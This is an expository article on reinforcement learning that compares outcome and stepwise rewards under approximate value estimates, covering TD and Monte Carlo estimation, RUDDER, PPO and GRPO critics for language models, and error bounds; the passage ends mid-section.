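# Outcome rewards and stepwise rewards when value estimates are approximate

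## Two ways to state a goal, and when they are equivalent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent or learner, learns to act by trial and error. Each action leads to a new situation, where the agent acts again. Its goal is to collect as much reward, a numerical score, as it can over the whole attempt. Whoever sets the task decides when to give rewards. An outcome reward is one score for the whole attempt, given after it ends. For example, a chess program gets +1 for a win and nothing for individual moves. A stepwise reward is a score for each action as it happens, such as a point for every empty can a cleaning robot picks up. Researchers who train language models call stepwise rewards process rewards.

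If a learner could calculate the long-run consequences of every action exactly, it would often settle on the same behaviour whether it was given outcome rewards or stepwise rewards. Real learners estimate those consequences from limited data, and then the choice between the two can matter a great deal. The exact case comes first because it establishes the equivalence that estimation errors can break.

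### Values and the Bellman equation

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, and a reward for each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a requirement on the state more than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

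An attempt lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. The sequence of states and actions in an attempt, τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H), is called a trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards, R(τ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Policies are ranked by the average return of the trajectories they produce, J(π) = E[R(τ)], with higher J being better.

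Choosing an action in the middle of an attempt takes finer quantities, all of them relative to some policy π:

- Vₕ(s), the state value, is the expected reward from step h to the end, starting in state s and following π.
- Qₕ(s, a), the action value, is the same expectation when the learner takes action a first and follows π afterwards.
- Aₕ(s, a) = Qₕ(s, a) − Vₕ(s), the advantage, measures how much better a is than what π does on average in that state.

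The Bellman equation ties each step to the next one:

Qₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + E[Vₕ₊₁(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, Vₕ is the average of Qₕ over the policy's actions, and the value after the last step is zero. So we can compute Q backwards from the last step, where it equals the reward. If Vₕ is instead the highest Qₕ over all actions, the same calculation gives the optimal values, and a policy that always picks the action with the highest optimal Q is optimal. "Exact values" means the results of this calculation done without error.

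### A chain of twenty steps

The comparison can be illustrated with a toy task in which each attempt has 20 steps. Each step offers two actions, one right and one wrong, and the learner does not know in advance which is which. Both actions lead to the next step, so the state is just the step number. Ren and Xie (2026) build proofs on chains of this shape in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*. Such chains are useful because their transitions are deterministic, which leaves the reward as the only source of difficulty.

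The chain can be given two different goals. In the additive version, each right action earns 1/20, so the return is the fraction of steps the learner got right. In the all-or-nothing version, the attempt earns 1 if all 20 actions are right and 0 otherwise. The same policy is best in both versions and earns 1 in each. A policy that flips a coin at every step earns 0.5 on average in the additive version and about one millionth (2⁻²⁰) in the all-or-nothing version.

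The two goals can rank imperfect policies differently. Suppose that on a 20-step task, one policy is right with probability 0.9 at every step, and another is always right on 19 steps and always wrong on the other. The second policy scores higher under the additive goal (0.95 against 0.90), but the first scores higher under the all-or-nothing goal (about 0.12 against 0).

Disagreements of this sort matter because training often cannot find an optimal policy. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying an objective by the orderings of all policies each can express, not by the best policy alone. They argue that when training cannot find an optimal policy, an objective that ranks the imperfect ones as the designer would is more likely to give a useful training signal.

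### Three differences under one name

"Outcome versus stepwise" can refer to when reward arrives, what the learner observes, or the form of the goal itself. These are separate, but in practice they often change together.

The simplest difference is timing. On the additive chain, the designer can give a reward of 1/20 after each correct action or give the total after step 20. The goal is the same sum either way.

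Observation concerns which rewards the learner sees. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, define the two kinds of supervision by their data. Process data include a reward for every state and action, while outcome data include the same states and actions but only the total reward R at the end. In both cases, the policy's value is the expected sum of step rewards. A learner that trains on old records may therefore never see the step rewards, even though the task has them. Conversely, a task could give its reward only at the end while the learner still sees how much each step contributed.

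The form of the goal is a different kind of thing. The all-or-nothing score is a product of twenty ones and zeros, not a sum, and it stays a product even if the learner sees a tick or a cross after every step. With those ticks and crosses available, exact planning is still easy. Ren and Xie show that a Bellman equation survives with multiplication in place of addition:

Qₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) × E[Vₕ₊₁(s′)]

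The step reward rₕ is 1 or 0, and the value after the last step is 1 instead of 0. V is then the probability of getting through the remaining steps without a fault, and choosing the action with the highest optimal Q is still optimal. Exact planning therefore works even though the goal is non-additive. The problem Ren and Xie find arises when a non-additive goal is combined with outcome-only data.

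### Moving an additive reward to the end

If a task's goal is a plain sum of step rewards, giving the whole sum as a single reward at the end leaves J(π) unchanged for every policy. Each trajectory keeps its return, and each policy still produces each trajectory with the same probability, because that probability depends on the policy and the transitions, not on the rewards. The ranking of policies is therefore unchanged too.

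*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer et al., 2018) calls two tasks return-equivalent when they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. Return-equivalent tasks have the same optimal policies. One can therefore combine stepwise rewards into a final score, or spread a final score over the steps, without changing the optimal policies, provided each trajectory's total stays the same.

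The equivalence requires a change to the state. The final reward depends on all the earlier steps, but in the Bellman equation a reward can depend only on the current state and action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore add the reward received so far to the state. The action value in the delayed task then equals the old action value plus the reward already received.

On the chain, suppose the learner has reached step 8 with five of its seven actions right, and will act perfectly after this step. With a reward at each step, the right action has a value of 13/20 and the wrong one 12/20. With a single reward at the end, the values are 18/20 and 17/20. The five past successes raise both values equally, so the gap between the actions is still 1/20 and the advantages do not change. However, the number of states grows from 20 to 210, because each step now needs a separate state for each possible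 score so far.

If the state leaves out the running total, an action's value depends on earlier actions, but the Bellman equation assumes it depends only on the current state and what follows. For example, the average payment after the right action at step 20 is 0.525 if the earlier actions were coin flips and 1 if they were perfect. In the additive case this does limited damage to the final choice, because the average payment after the wrong action rises by the same amount, from 0.475 to 0.95. But if a learner stores one number for "right action at step 20", that number will drift as the learner's behaviour at earlier steps improves.

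### What discounting changes

The equivalence also requires every reward to count the same whenever it arrives. Many learners instead discount future rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, somewhat below 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of its weight.

Moving the rewards to the end can then change which policy is better. Compare a policy that is right only on the first ten steps of the additive chain with one that is right only on the last eleven, using a lower discount factor of 0.9. With stepwise rewards, the first policy scores higher, at about 0.33 against 0.13. If the total is given at the end instead, both totals shrink by the same factor, so the second policy scores higher because it has more successes. To keep the original ranking, the designer would have to give the discounted sum at the end instead of the plain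 sum, and could scale it up to offset the delay.

Dropping the discount can also cause a problem when attempts vary in length. One of Sutton and Barto's exercises describes a maze robot that gets +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discount. The robot doesn't improve, because any policy that eventually escapes already earns the maximum return of 1, however long it takes. A reward of −1 for each step before escape would favor faster escapes, and so would adding a discount to the original reward. The +1 and −1 rewards therefore define different goals here, and would do so even if the value estimates were exact.

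### Goals that need memory

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal over time steps. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out to specify what a goal must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold, rather than confirming or refuting it outright.

Whether a reward can express a goal depends partly on what counts as a goal. If the goal is a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, a suitable reward always exists. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs one by assigning +1 to the action that policy would take and −1 to any other. If the goal is a full set of preferences, a sum of rewards can express it only when the preferences meet an extra additivity condition. Otherwise, the reward needs a second signal that multiplies later rewards.

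The all-or-nothing chain fails the additivity condition when the state is only the step number. A policy that is wrong at every step gets a reward of 0, and so does a policy that is right at exactly one step. For step rewards to reproduce that tie, the right action at that step must receive no more reward than the wrong one. The same holds for each of the twenty steps, so the perfect policy would have to tie with all the others, which it does not.

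The problem goes away if the state includes a flag that records whether the learner has made a mistake yet. The learner then receives a reward of 1 at step 20 if the flag is clear and the last action is right. This reward depends only on the current state and action, so the ordinary Bellman equation applies, and the number of states grows from 20 to 39. Whether a reward is non-additive therefore always depends on how the state is defined. *Reward Machines* (2020) generalizes this use of memory. A small machine with finitely many memory states runs beside the task, and the reward is Markovian in the pair of task state and memory state. In the mining example in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent must find equipment, then platinum or gold, then reach the marketplace, and is rewarded only there. Standard learning algorithms work once the machine tracks which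 stage the agent has reached.

A machine of this kind has finite memory, so it cannot keep an unlimited count of visits to a state. Even a limited count multiplies the number of states the learner has to evaluate.

On the chain, the values depend on memory but the best policy does not, because it takes the right action at each step whatever came before. For other goals, the policy needs memory too. Suppose an attempt scores 1 only if the last action matches a colour shown early on. If the final state doesn't show the colour, a policy that sees only that state can only guess. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (2021) proves that a general class of delayed-reward problems includes tasks like this, where no optimal policy depends on the current state alone.

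In theory, any score for a trajectory can be turned into an ordinary final reward by letting the state hold the entire history. But Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive ways of stating an objective are intractable to optimise in general.

### When the values are only estimates

A learner with exact values can pick the better action no matter how small the difference in value is. Under the coin-flipping policy, at step 1 of the all-or-nothing chain with the mistake flag in the state, the right action is worth 2⁻¹⁹, about two millionths, and the wrong action is worth 0. A learner whose estimates are off by a thousandth cannot tell these two actions apart.

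On the additive chain, the gap is 0.05 at every step, whatever the policy does elsewhere. A learner that sees step rewards can observe this gap directly. A learner that sees only totals must detect it despite the variation from the other nineteen coin flips, which has a standard deviation of about 0.11. The timing of rewards and what the learner observes therefore already affect how hard it is to find the best policy, even though they don't change which policy is best.

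Ren and Xie ask what a learner loses when it gets one label for the whole trajectory instead of H separate reward observations. The wider question is how large the errors in the learner's value estimates become under each form of reward, and when they make it choose the wrong action.

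## How value estimates learn from late and early rewards

A learner that cannot calculate values has to estimate them from past attempts. It can use the rewards that followed a state, its current estimates for the states that came next, or a mixture of the two. Relying more on current estimates makes the new estimates less noisy, but a late reward then takes longer to affect the estimates for early states.

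### Four ways to update an estimate

The main methods share one rule. After visiting a state s, the learner moves its estimate part of the way towards a target:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [target − V(s)]

The fraction α is the step size. In the Monte Carlo method, the target is the sum of all rewards from s to the end of the attempt, so the learner can't update until the attempt ends. In one-step temporal-difference (TD) learning, the target is the next reward plus the current estimate for the next state, so the learner can update after every action. Using one estimate in the target for another is called bootstrapping.

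Two other methods lie between one-step TD and Monte Carlo. The target of a k-step update is the sum of k actual rewards and the value estimate for the state reached after them. TD(λ) averages the k-step targets for every k, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ for each extra step. TD(0) is one-step TD, and TD(1) is Monte Carlo.

| Method | Target at step h | Source of bias | Source of variance |
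|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | rₕ + … + r_H | None in the target | Everything random until the end |
| One-step TD | rₕ + V(sₕ₊₁) | Error in the next estimate | One reward and one transition |
| k-step TD | rₕ + … + rₕ₊ₖ₋₁ + V(sₕ₊ₖ) | Error in the estimate k steps on | k rewards and transitions |
| TD(λ) | Weighted average of the k-step targets | Errors in all later estimates, less as λ nears 1 | Grows as λ nears 1 |

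Even Monte Carlo estimates begin with some bias, because the learner starts from a guess. With a fixed step size α, that guess still has a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ after n updates. A fixed step size also leaves permanent noise in the estimate. Arjona-Medina and colleagues derive that the variance of the estimate settles at α/(2 − α) times the variance of the target, or about 5% of it for α = 0.1.

### The tradeoff in one inequality

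Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, turned the tradeoff between bias and variance into a theorem. Their learner evaluates a fixed policy in phases. In each phase it collects n new trajectories from every state and replaces each estimate with the average of the n k-step targets. Let Δₜ be the largest error at any state after phase t, and let rewards lie between −1 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

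Δₜ ≤ [(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)] × √(3 log(k/δ)/n) + γᵏ × Δₜ₋₁

The first term is the variance. The square root bounds how much an average of n rewards is likely to differ from its true mean, and the fraction in front equals 1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹, the total weight of the k rewards in the target. This term grows with k and shrinks with n. The second term is the bias, which is the old error discounted over k steps. It shrinks as k grows, but collecting more trajectories in the current phase does not reduce it.

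Applying the inequality repeatedly gives a learning curve, which Kearns and Singh plot for n = 3,000, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, starting from an error of 1. With k = 25, the bound drops to about 0.76 after one phase but never falls below 0.74. With k = 1, the bound is still 0.95 after one phase, but it falls below the k = 25 bound in the seventh phase and levels off at 0.48. It is therefore best to start with long backups and shorten them as the estimates improve. These curves are upper bounds, but in a simulation of five states arranged in a ring, longer backups also learned faster and ended with larger errors.

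The theorem assumes that any reward might be noisy. If the only reward comes at the end, a k-step target for an early state consists of k zero rewards and an old value estimate. The zero rewards have no noise to average away, and all the target's information about the outcome comes from the bias term.

Singh and Dayan, in *Analytical Mean Squared Error Curves in Temporal Difference Learning*, studied tasks where the only reward comes at the end. They calculated exact error curves, rather than bounds, for small chains. A larger λ generally gave faster learning but a larger final error, and a high λ worked best when the initial value estimates were far off. On one five-state chain, the average of more than 15 million simulated runs still did not match the exact curve, because a few runs had enormous errors.

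### One reward travelling back along the chain

The 20-step chain can show the bias without variance. Suppose the policy always takes the right action and nothing is random, so Monte Carlo estimates have no variance. The true value of the first state is then 1, whether the reward is 1 at the end or 1/20 per step. All estimates start at zero, the step size is 0.1, and the learner updates each state once per attempt, in the order it visits them. After n attempts, the Monte Carlo estimate for the first state is 1 − 0.9ⁿ under either reward, which is 0.88 after 20 attempts.

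One-step TD with a single reward at the end is much slower. The first attempt changes only the last state, from 0 to 0.1. The second attempt raises the state before it to 0.01. The first state does not move until attempt 20, and then only to 10⁻²⁰. If E(k, n) is the estimate after n attempts for the state with k steps to go, then

E(k, n) = 0.9 × E(k, n−1) + 0.1 × E(k−1, n−1), with E(0, n) = 1

The same recursion gives the probability of at least k successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability 0.1, so E(k, n) equals that binomial probability. For the first state, k is 20. After 100 attempts, the expected number of successes is only 10, and the estimate is about 0.002. After 200 attempts, the estimate is about 0.53.

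With a reward of 1/20 per step, each of the 20 rewards travels back separately, and those near the start have little distance to cover. The first state's estimate is the average of the 20 binomial probabilities for k = 1 to 20, which is about 0.50 after 100 attempts and 0.92 after 200. The estimate is still biased, but it already includes the 0.05 that the first right action earns, which is what the learner needs to choose that action.

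### Traces, replay and the order of updates

Much of this gap comes from the update method, and several standard changes reduce it. The table gives the first state's estimate, which should be 1.

| Method | After 100 attempts | After 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One-step TD, reward at the end | 0.002 | 0.53 |
| The same, updating the last state first | 0.014 | 0.70 |
| One-step TD, 1/20 per step | 0.50 | 0.92 |
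| Five-step TD, reward at the end | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| TD(0.9), reward at the end | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Monte Carlo, either reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Updating the states in reverse order lets the reward reach all 20 states in one attempt, but each state passes on only a tenth of the change. At this step size, reversing the order gives the same benefit as exactly 19 extra attempts. With a step size of 1, a single backward pass would carry the full reward to the start, but it would also erase what was learned from earlier attempts, which is a serious problem when outcomes are random.

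Five-step targets do far better because the reward needs only four jumps to reach the start. TD(0.9) can get a similar result with eligibility traces, which are fading records of the states visited in the current attempt. When a reward differs from what the learner expected, the learner adjusts every state's estimate in proportion to that state's trace. A state 19 steps back has a trace of 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14, so the first attempt changes even the first state's estimate. The table assumes that the learner applies these adjustments after the attempt ends. Over 200 steps the trace would fall to less than a billionth, so λ has to be closer to 1 for longer tasks.

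Replay means storing past attempts and updating from them many times. On this chain, 200 passes over one stored attempt give the same 0.53 as 200 new attempts, and enough passes give the exact answer. A late reward therefore spreads slowly partly because it needs many updates, which replay can provide without new data. In a random task, replay cannot remove the error from having seen only a few outcomes.

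### RUDDER's analysis of delay

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the pattern on the chain holds generally. If all estimates start at zero and the only reward comes at the end, a state i steps before the last one gets its first update no earlier than attempt i + 1, and that update is αⁱ⁺¹ times the reward. They conclude that TD needs exponentially many updates to correct its bias.

The conclusion is stronger than the theorem about the first update. On the chain, the first update is exponentially small, but the number of attempts needed to reach half the true value grows only linearly with the delay, by about ten per extra step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues limit the exponential claim to learners that take random paths, or whose step size falls as 1/i at the ith update. The step size matters a great deal. With 1/i, the first state of the chain would need roughly 200 million attempts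 to reach 0.5, whereas Monte Carlo would be exactly right after one.

In their analysis of Monte Carlo estimates, randomness in a late reward adds variance to the value estimate of every earlier state that can lead to it. Going backwards from the reward, the number of affected states grows exponentially at first, then linearly once most states are affected.

RUDDER moves the reward to the steps that caused it. A neural network with memory processes the attempt and predicts the final return after each step. The change in the prediction at each step becomes the reward for that step. If the predictions are perfect, the expected future reward is always zero, so estimating an action's value only requires averaging its immediate reward. Any prediction error left at the end is added as a final correction, so every attempt keeps its original total reward.

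On the additive chain with a coin-flipping policy, perfect redistribution would give each right action after the first +0.025 and each wrong one −0.025. On the all-or-nothing chain, it would give the first right action about 0.000002 and the last one 0.5. Redistribution removes the delay, but it cannot enlarge a tiny difference in value.

On small tasks built to have long delays, RUDDER learned much faster than TD(λ) and Monte Carlo. Across 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to a standard learner sped up learning on 32 and slowed it on 20, with the clearest gains in games with long delays. RUDDER's network takes time to train, works poorly on very long attempts and can create misleading rewards. Later methods simplified the idea, and *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that spreads the return evenly over all steps.

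### When bootstrapping saves data

So far bootstrapping looks like a disadvantage, because the always-right policy has no variance for it to reduce. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) shows when bootstrapping helps. It compares Monte Carlo with a batch version of TD that solves for fully consistent estimates, so slow propagation does not affect the comparison.

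In their example, a shop tests 100 versions of a web page. A few visitors click through to the checkout, and a few of those buy. Monte Carlo estimates each version's value only from its own buyers, who may be very few. TD first estimates the chance of a sale at the checkout, using all visitors who got there, whichever version they saw. It then multiplies that chance by each version's click rate. TD benefits from pooling data from attempts that start differently and then reach the same state.

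Cheikhi and Russo prove that this pooling explains the whole difference. For a large dataset, the squared error of TD at state s divided by that of Monte Carlo equals C(s), the average share of visits to each later state that came through s. The average gives more weight to states that s often leads to and where the next step is most uncertain. If attempts from s never share a later state with other attempts, C(s) is 1 and TD has no advantage. In a simulated process with five states at each of 120 stages, the squared error of TD was about a fifth of Monte Carlo's.

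A learner compares values to choose between actions, and TD's advantage over Monte Carlo can be larger when estimating the differences between values. In the same simulation, TD was up to 100 times better at estimating the difference between two states. Once two attempts reach the same state, TD uses the same estimate for the rest of both, so any error in that estimate cancels. TD's squared error therefore depends on how soon two attempts can reach the same state, while Monte Carlo's grows with the length of the task.

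The additive chain under the coin-flipping policy is an extreme case. With stepwise rewards, both first actions lead straight to step 2. After trying each action once, batch TD gives the exact difference between them, 0.05. Monte Carlo compares two averages of noisy totals, and it needs about 76 attempts before the gap is twice its standard error.

If the learner sees only the total at the end, and the state is still just the step number, the same pooling prevents TD from telling the first actions apart. Both earn nothing immediately and lead to step 2, so TD gives them equal values and credits only the last action, however much data the learner has. Monte Carlo still finds the difference because it links each total to the action taken. Adding the running total to the state corrects TD's mistake, but the learner must be able to see that total, and attempts with different totals no longer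 share a state. Cheikhi and Russo describe the extreme case, in which the state keeps the entire history, attempts never pool, and TD gives the same answer as Monte Carlo.

### Tests with neural networks

These results assume a separate stored value for each state. In *TD or not TD*, Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2018) tested neural networks that learned from images, mostly in a 3D maze where the agent collects health kits. Their Monte Carlo learner added up rewards over at most the next 32 steps, which limits variance but leaves out later rewards. They compared it with TD learners that used 5 or 20 actual rewards before bootstrapping.

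Delaying rewards lowered every method's scores. When each reward came two steps late, scores fell by 8–12% for the Monte Carlo and 20-step learners and by 30–40% for the 5-step learners. At a delay of 32 steps, all of them failed. Monte Carlo declined the least, which is surprising if one expects bootstrapping to be better suited to late rewards. It also performed about as well as 20-step TD Q-learning when rewards were rare.

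The result reversed when the only reward came at the end of the attempt. The Monte Carlo learner scored 43.3, while 20-step TD scored 75.9. Amiranashvili and colleagues attribute this to the Monte Carlo learner's limited horizon. The final reward contributes to very few of its updates, whereas TD can pass that reward further back. The test therefore provides little evidence about Monte Carlo with full returns.

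They also suggest that Monte Carlo does well elsewhere because a network learning to interpret images benefits from targets that are real outcomes rather than its own estimates. To check this, they trained the visual part of the network with each method, froze it, and retrained only the top layers on a combat task. The final scores were 31.8 and 35.2 when the visual part was trained with Monte Carlo, depending on how they trained the top layers, compared with 18.0 and 19.9 when it was trained with TD.

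### Learned critics in language models

Values are hard to estimate when training a language model to solve problems. Each action is a token (a word or piece of a word), and the state is all the text so far. The reward is often a single 1 or 0 for the final answer. Once two answers differ by a token, they never share a state again, so the pooling that Cheikhi and Russo describe does not occur. Bootstrapping can therefore save data here only if a network generalises between similar texts.

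For years the usual method was Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. It makes a token more likely if its estimated advantage is positive and less likely if negative. The estimates come partly from a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from unfinished text. According to *Le Critique* (2026), the critic is typically a copy of the language model that outputs a single number. PPO usually estimates the advantage by subtracting the critic's value for the current state from the TD(λ) target, a calculation called generalized advantage estimation, or GAE.

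With λ = 0.95 and an answer of 1,000 tokens, the real outcome's weight in the first token's advantage is 0.95⁹⁹⁹, or less than 10⁻²². The rest of the advantage comes from the critic's estimates. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces PPO's failures on long reasoning to this decay of the reward signal and to bias in the critic's initial values. Its method, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on answers from the initial policy. It also uses separate λ values for the critic and the policy, so the critic can learn from real outcomes while the policy keeps some bootstrapping. VC-PPO clearly beat ordinary PPO on tests of mathematics, programming and science.

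A later method, VAPO, also adjusts λ to the length of the answer, H. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule as λ = 1 − 1/(αH), where α now controls bootstrapping and is not the step size. The real outcome then keeps a weight of at least about e^(−1/α) at every token, however long the answer is. This minimum is about 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.51 for α = 1.5.

*VinePPO* (2024) replaces the critic with sampling. Text generation can restart from any point, so the learner has the current policy complete an unfinished answer K times and averages the results. The estimate is unbiased but takes a lot of computation, because the learner needs new completions at every point it scores. Even nine completions leave a standard error of about 0.17 when the chance of success is one half.

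*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) uses the same kind of measurement to evaluate PPO critics on ALFWorld, a simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated online store. It compares the critics with averages over repeated completions to check whether they rank pairs of actions correctly. Accuracy fell as the number of remaining steps grew, and was close to chance far from the end. The critic's training error fell at first and then rose. A critic can therefore predict returns reasonably well and still be of little use for choosing between actions, because returns differ much less between actions than between easy and hard situations.

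### Group averages without a critic

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, needs no critic. For each problem the policy writes a group of answers, and every token in answer i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 2 of 16 answers are correct, each token in those two gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each token in the other 14 gets about −0.38. This is Monte Carlo estimation with the group average as the baseline. It uses no bootstrapping, so it has no bias from a critic, but it treats every token in an answer alike. When an answer fails because of one mistake, training lowers the probability of its correct steps as much as that of the mistake. Training favors correct steps over mistakes only on average, across many answers.

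GRPO became the common choice after DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. The training bases the outcome reward on an automatic check of the final answer and compares that reward with the group average, so it needs neither step scores nor a second large network. According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers who then dropped critics cited lower memory use, simpler code and the unreliability of learned values. *Le Critique* notes that removing a badly fitted critic can also improve results.

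The method is weak when success is rare, because every advantage is zero if all answers in a group get the same reward. A policy that is right with probability 0.9 at each step of the all-or-nothing chain succeeds 12% of the time, so about one in eight groups of 16 answers would contain no success, and the policy would learn nothing from them. A policy that flips a coin at each step would learn nothing from almost every group.

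### The return of critics on long tasks

In 2026 several teams returned to critics when training models on tasks with dozens of actions. *T1* (2026) describes an agent that works in a computer terminal, and explains why its developers chose PPO after also trying GRPO. Long attempts take a lot of compute, and GRPO runs many of them on the same task, while PPO can run them on different tasks. GRPO also has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group. The overhead of group averages therefore grows with the length of the task, while the overhead of a critic stays bounded.

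Wei and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs on simulated control, mathematics and terminal tasks. All rewards came at the end. They varied how much PPO bootstrapped and how many attempts each method used per update, called the batch size. Their analysis has the same structure as Kearns and Singh's inequality. How closely an update points in the right direction is approximately

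c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the batch size, ν measures noise and c measures how well the method's average update lines up with the ideal one. Larger batches remove noise, but they cannot raise the result above c, and a biased critic lowers c.

The experiments mostly fit this account. PPO generally led with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew. On terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up when tasks were longer. In Pendulum, a simple balancing task, GRPO overtook the most heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 4 when attempts had 5 steps, at 256 with 25 steps, and at 65,536 with 200 steps.

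Critics saved computation only when batches were small. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours versus 342). At 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computing time. Wei and colleagues ran each terminal setting only once, and their critics had access to reference answers or grading tests that the policy did not, so an ordinary critic might do worse.

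In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline for real outcomes, scored almost the same as lightly bootstrapped PPO at every batch size. This suggests that bootstrapping is not the main source of the benefit. Much of the benefit may instead come from the critic predicting how hard a situation is, which reduces noise without replacing the real outcome with an estimate.

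*FOCUS* (2026) aims to give its critic better data by adding the repeated completions of *VinePPO*, but generates them only where they should reduce the critic's error most. With the same amount of generated text per training step, it beat GRPO and *VinePPO* on legal reasoning, web research and finding relevant code. On one research benchmark, it led the best alternative by 7.2 points.

Training can also assign step-by-step credit without a critic if attempts return to the same situation, such as the same page of a website. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a method called GiGPO that finds these shared states and compares the later returns of the different actions taken there. This restores some of the pooling that full text histories prevent. But often only a few attempts pass through a given state, and the comparison is then very noisy.

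## How value errors and model errors grow into bad decisions

A wrong value estimate does harm only when it changes an action. The harm then depends on how many decisions go wrong and whether errors at different steps add up or cancel. Several theorems bound the loss for both outcome rewards and stepwise rewards, so the form of the reward can change a bound only by changing the quantities that go into it.

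### From a fitting error to a policy's loss

Value iteration finds optimal values by starting from a guess V and applying the Bellman equation to every state, again and again. Each round replaces V with TV, where

(TV)(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

With exact arithmetic, the guesses converge to the optimal values V*. When there are too many states to store, approximate value iteration fits a function, such as a neural network, to TV at sampled states, and the fit is never perfect. Suppose each fit is off by at most ε at any state, and the learner ends up with the greedy policy, which takes the action that looks best under the latest V.

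Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, gives a short proof of how much return this policy can lose. Applying T shrinks the existing error by a factor of γ, and the new fit adds up to ε. The error in the values therefore settles at no more than ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). If the values are off by Δ, the learner can overrate the action it picks by γΔ and underrate the best action by γΔ, so one decision can cost up to 2γΔ. Over the discounted future, these costs add up to 2γΔ/(1 − γ). Putting the two steps together gives

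loss ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, the first step multiplies ε by 100 and the second by 198, for a total factor of 19,800. If the reward at each time step is between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.005.

The bound describes a worst case, in which the learner's errors all push the same way and its value function keeps changing from round to round. If the value function converges, a second bound in Munos's paper limits the loss to 2ε/(1 − γ), or 200ε when γ = 0.99. Similarly, in a task that ends after H steps, a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each step loses at most 2Hε, because it can overrate its own policy by at most Hε and underrate the best policy by at most Hε.

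Even 2Hε is pessimistic for the additive chain, because errors passed back from later steps cancel when the two actions are compared. Only the fitting errors at the current step can change the choice, and at least one of them has to reach 0.025 to do so.

### Average errors and coverage

Most learning methods minimise an average error over the data, which says little about the worst state. Munos, in *Finite-Time Bounds for Sampling-Based Fitted Dynamic Programming*, sets out a version of the bound for averages:

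average loss ≤ [2γ / (1 − γ)²] × C^(1/p) × average error

The loss is averaged over the starting states the designer cares about, and the error is averaged over the states in the data. Setting p = 1 means averaging absolute errors, and p = 2 means taking the root mean square. The new factor C, a concentrability coefficient, is the largest ratio of how often some sequence of policies could visit a state in the future to how often that state appears in the data. A visit t steps ahead is weighted in proportion to tγᵗ⁻¹, so with γ = 0.99, visits about 100 steps ahead count most.

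C appears because the average error can be small even when the error at a rare state is large, and a new policy may visit that state all the time. The size of C depends on how it is defined. In a deterministic chain of N states with uniform data, each transition leads with probability 1 to a state that makes up 1/N of the data, so a coefficient based on single transitions equals N. Munos shows that a coefficient based on discounted future visits can stay small in the same chain for any N.

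Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, tighten this partly by replacing the largest ratio with a root mean square over the data, so a huge ratio at a very rare state counts for less. In their example, a policy drifts towards one end of a 1,000-state chain. The largest ratio grows to 1,000, but the root mean square grows only to about 32.

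Farahmand and colleagues' second improvement accounts for when errors happen. Each later round multiplies an error's weight by γ. With γ = 0.99, an error made 100 rounds before the end counts about 37% as much as one made in the last round, and an error made 500 rounds before the end counts less than 1% as much. They therefore suggest saving data and computing power for the later rounds, for example by using more samples as training goes on.

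### State-action and trajectory concentrability

These bounds compare states because the learner in Munos's analysis has a simulator and can try every action in each sampled state. A learner with only a fixed set of records also needs the right actions to appear in them. Let π be the policy to be evaluated and μ the policy that produced the data. State-action concentrability is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of

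(probability that π reaches s at step h and takes a) / (the same probability under μ)

Trajectory concentrability is the largest ratio, over whole trajectories τ, of

(probability that π produces τ) / (probability that μ produces τ)

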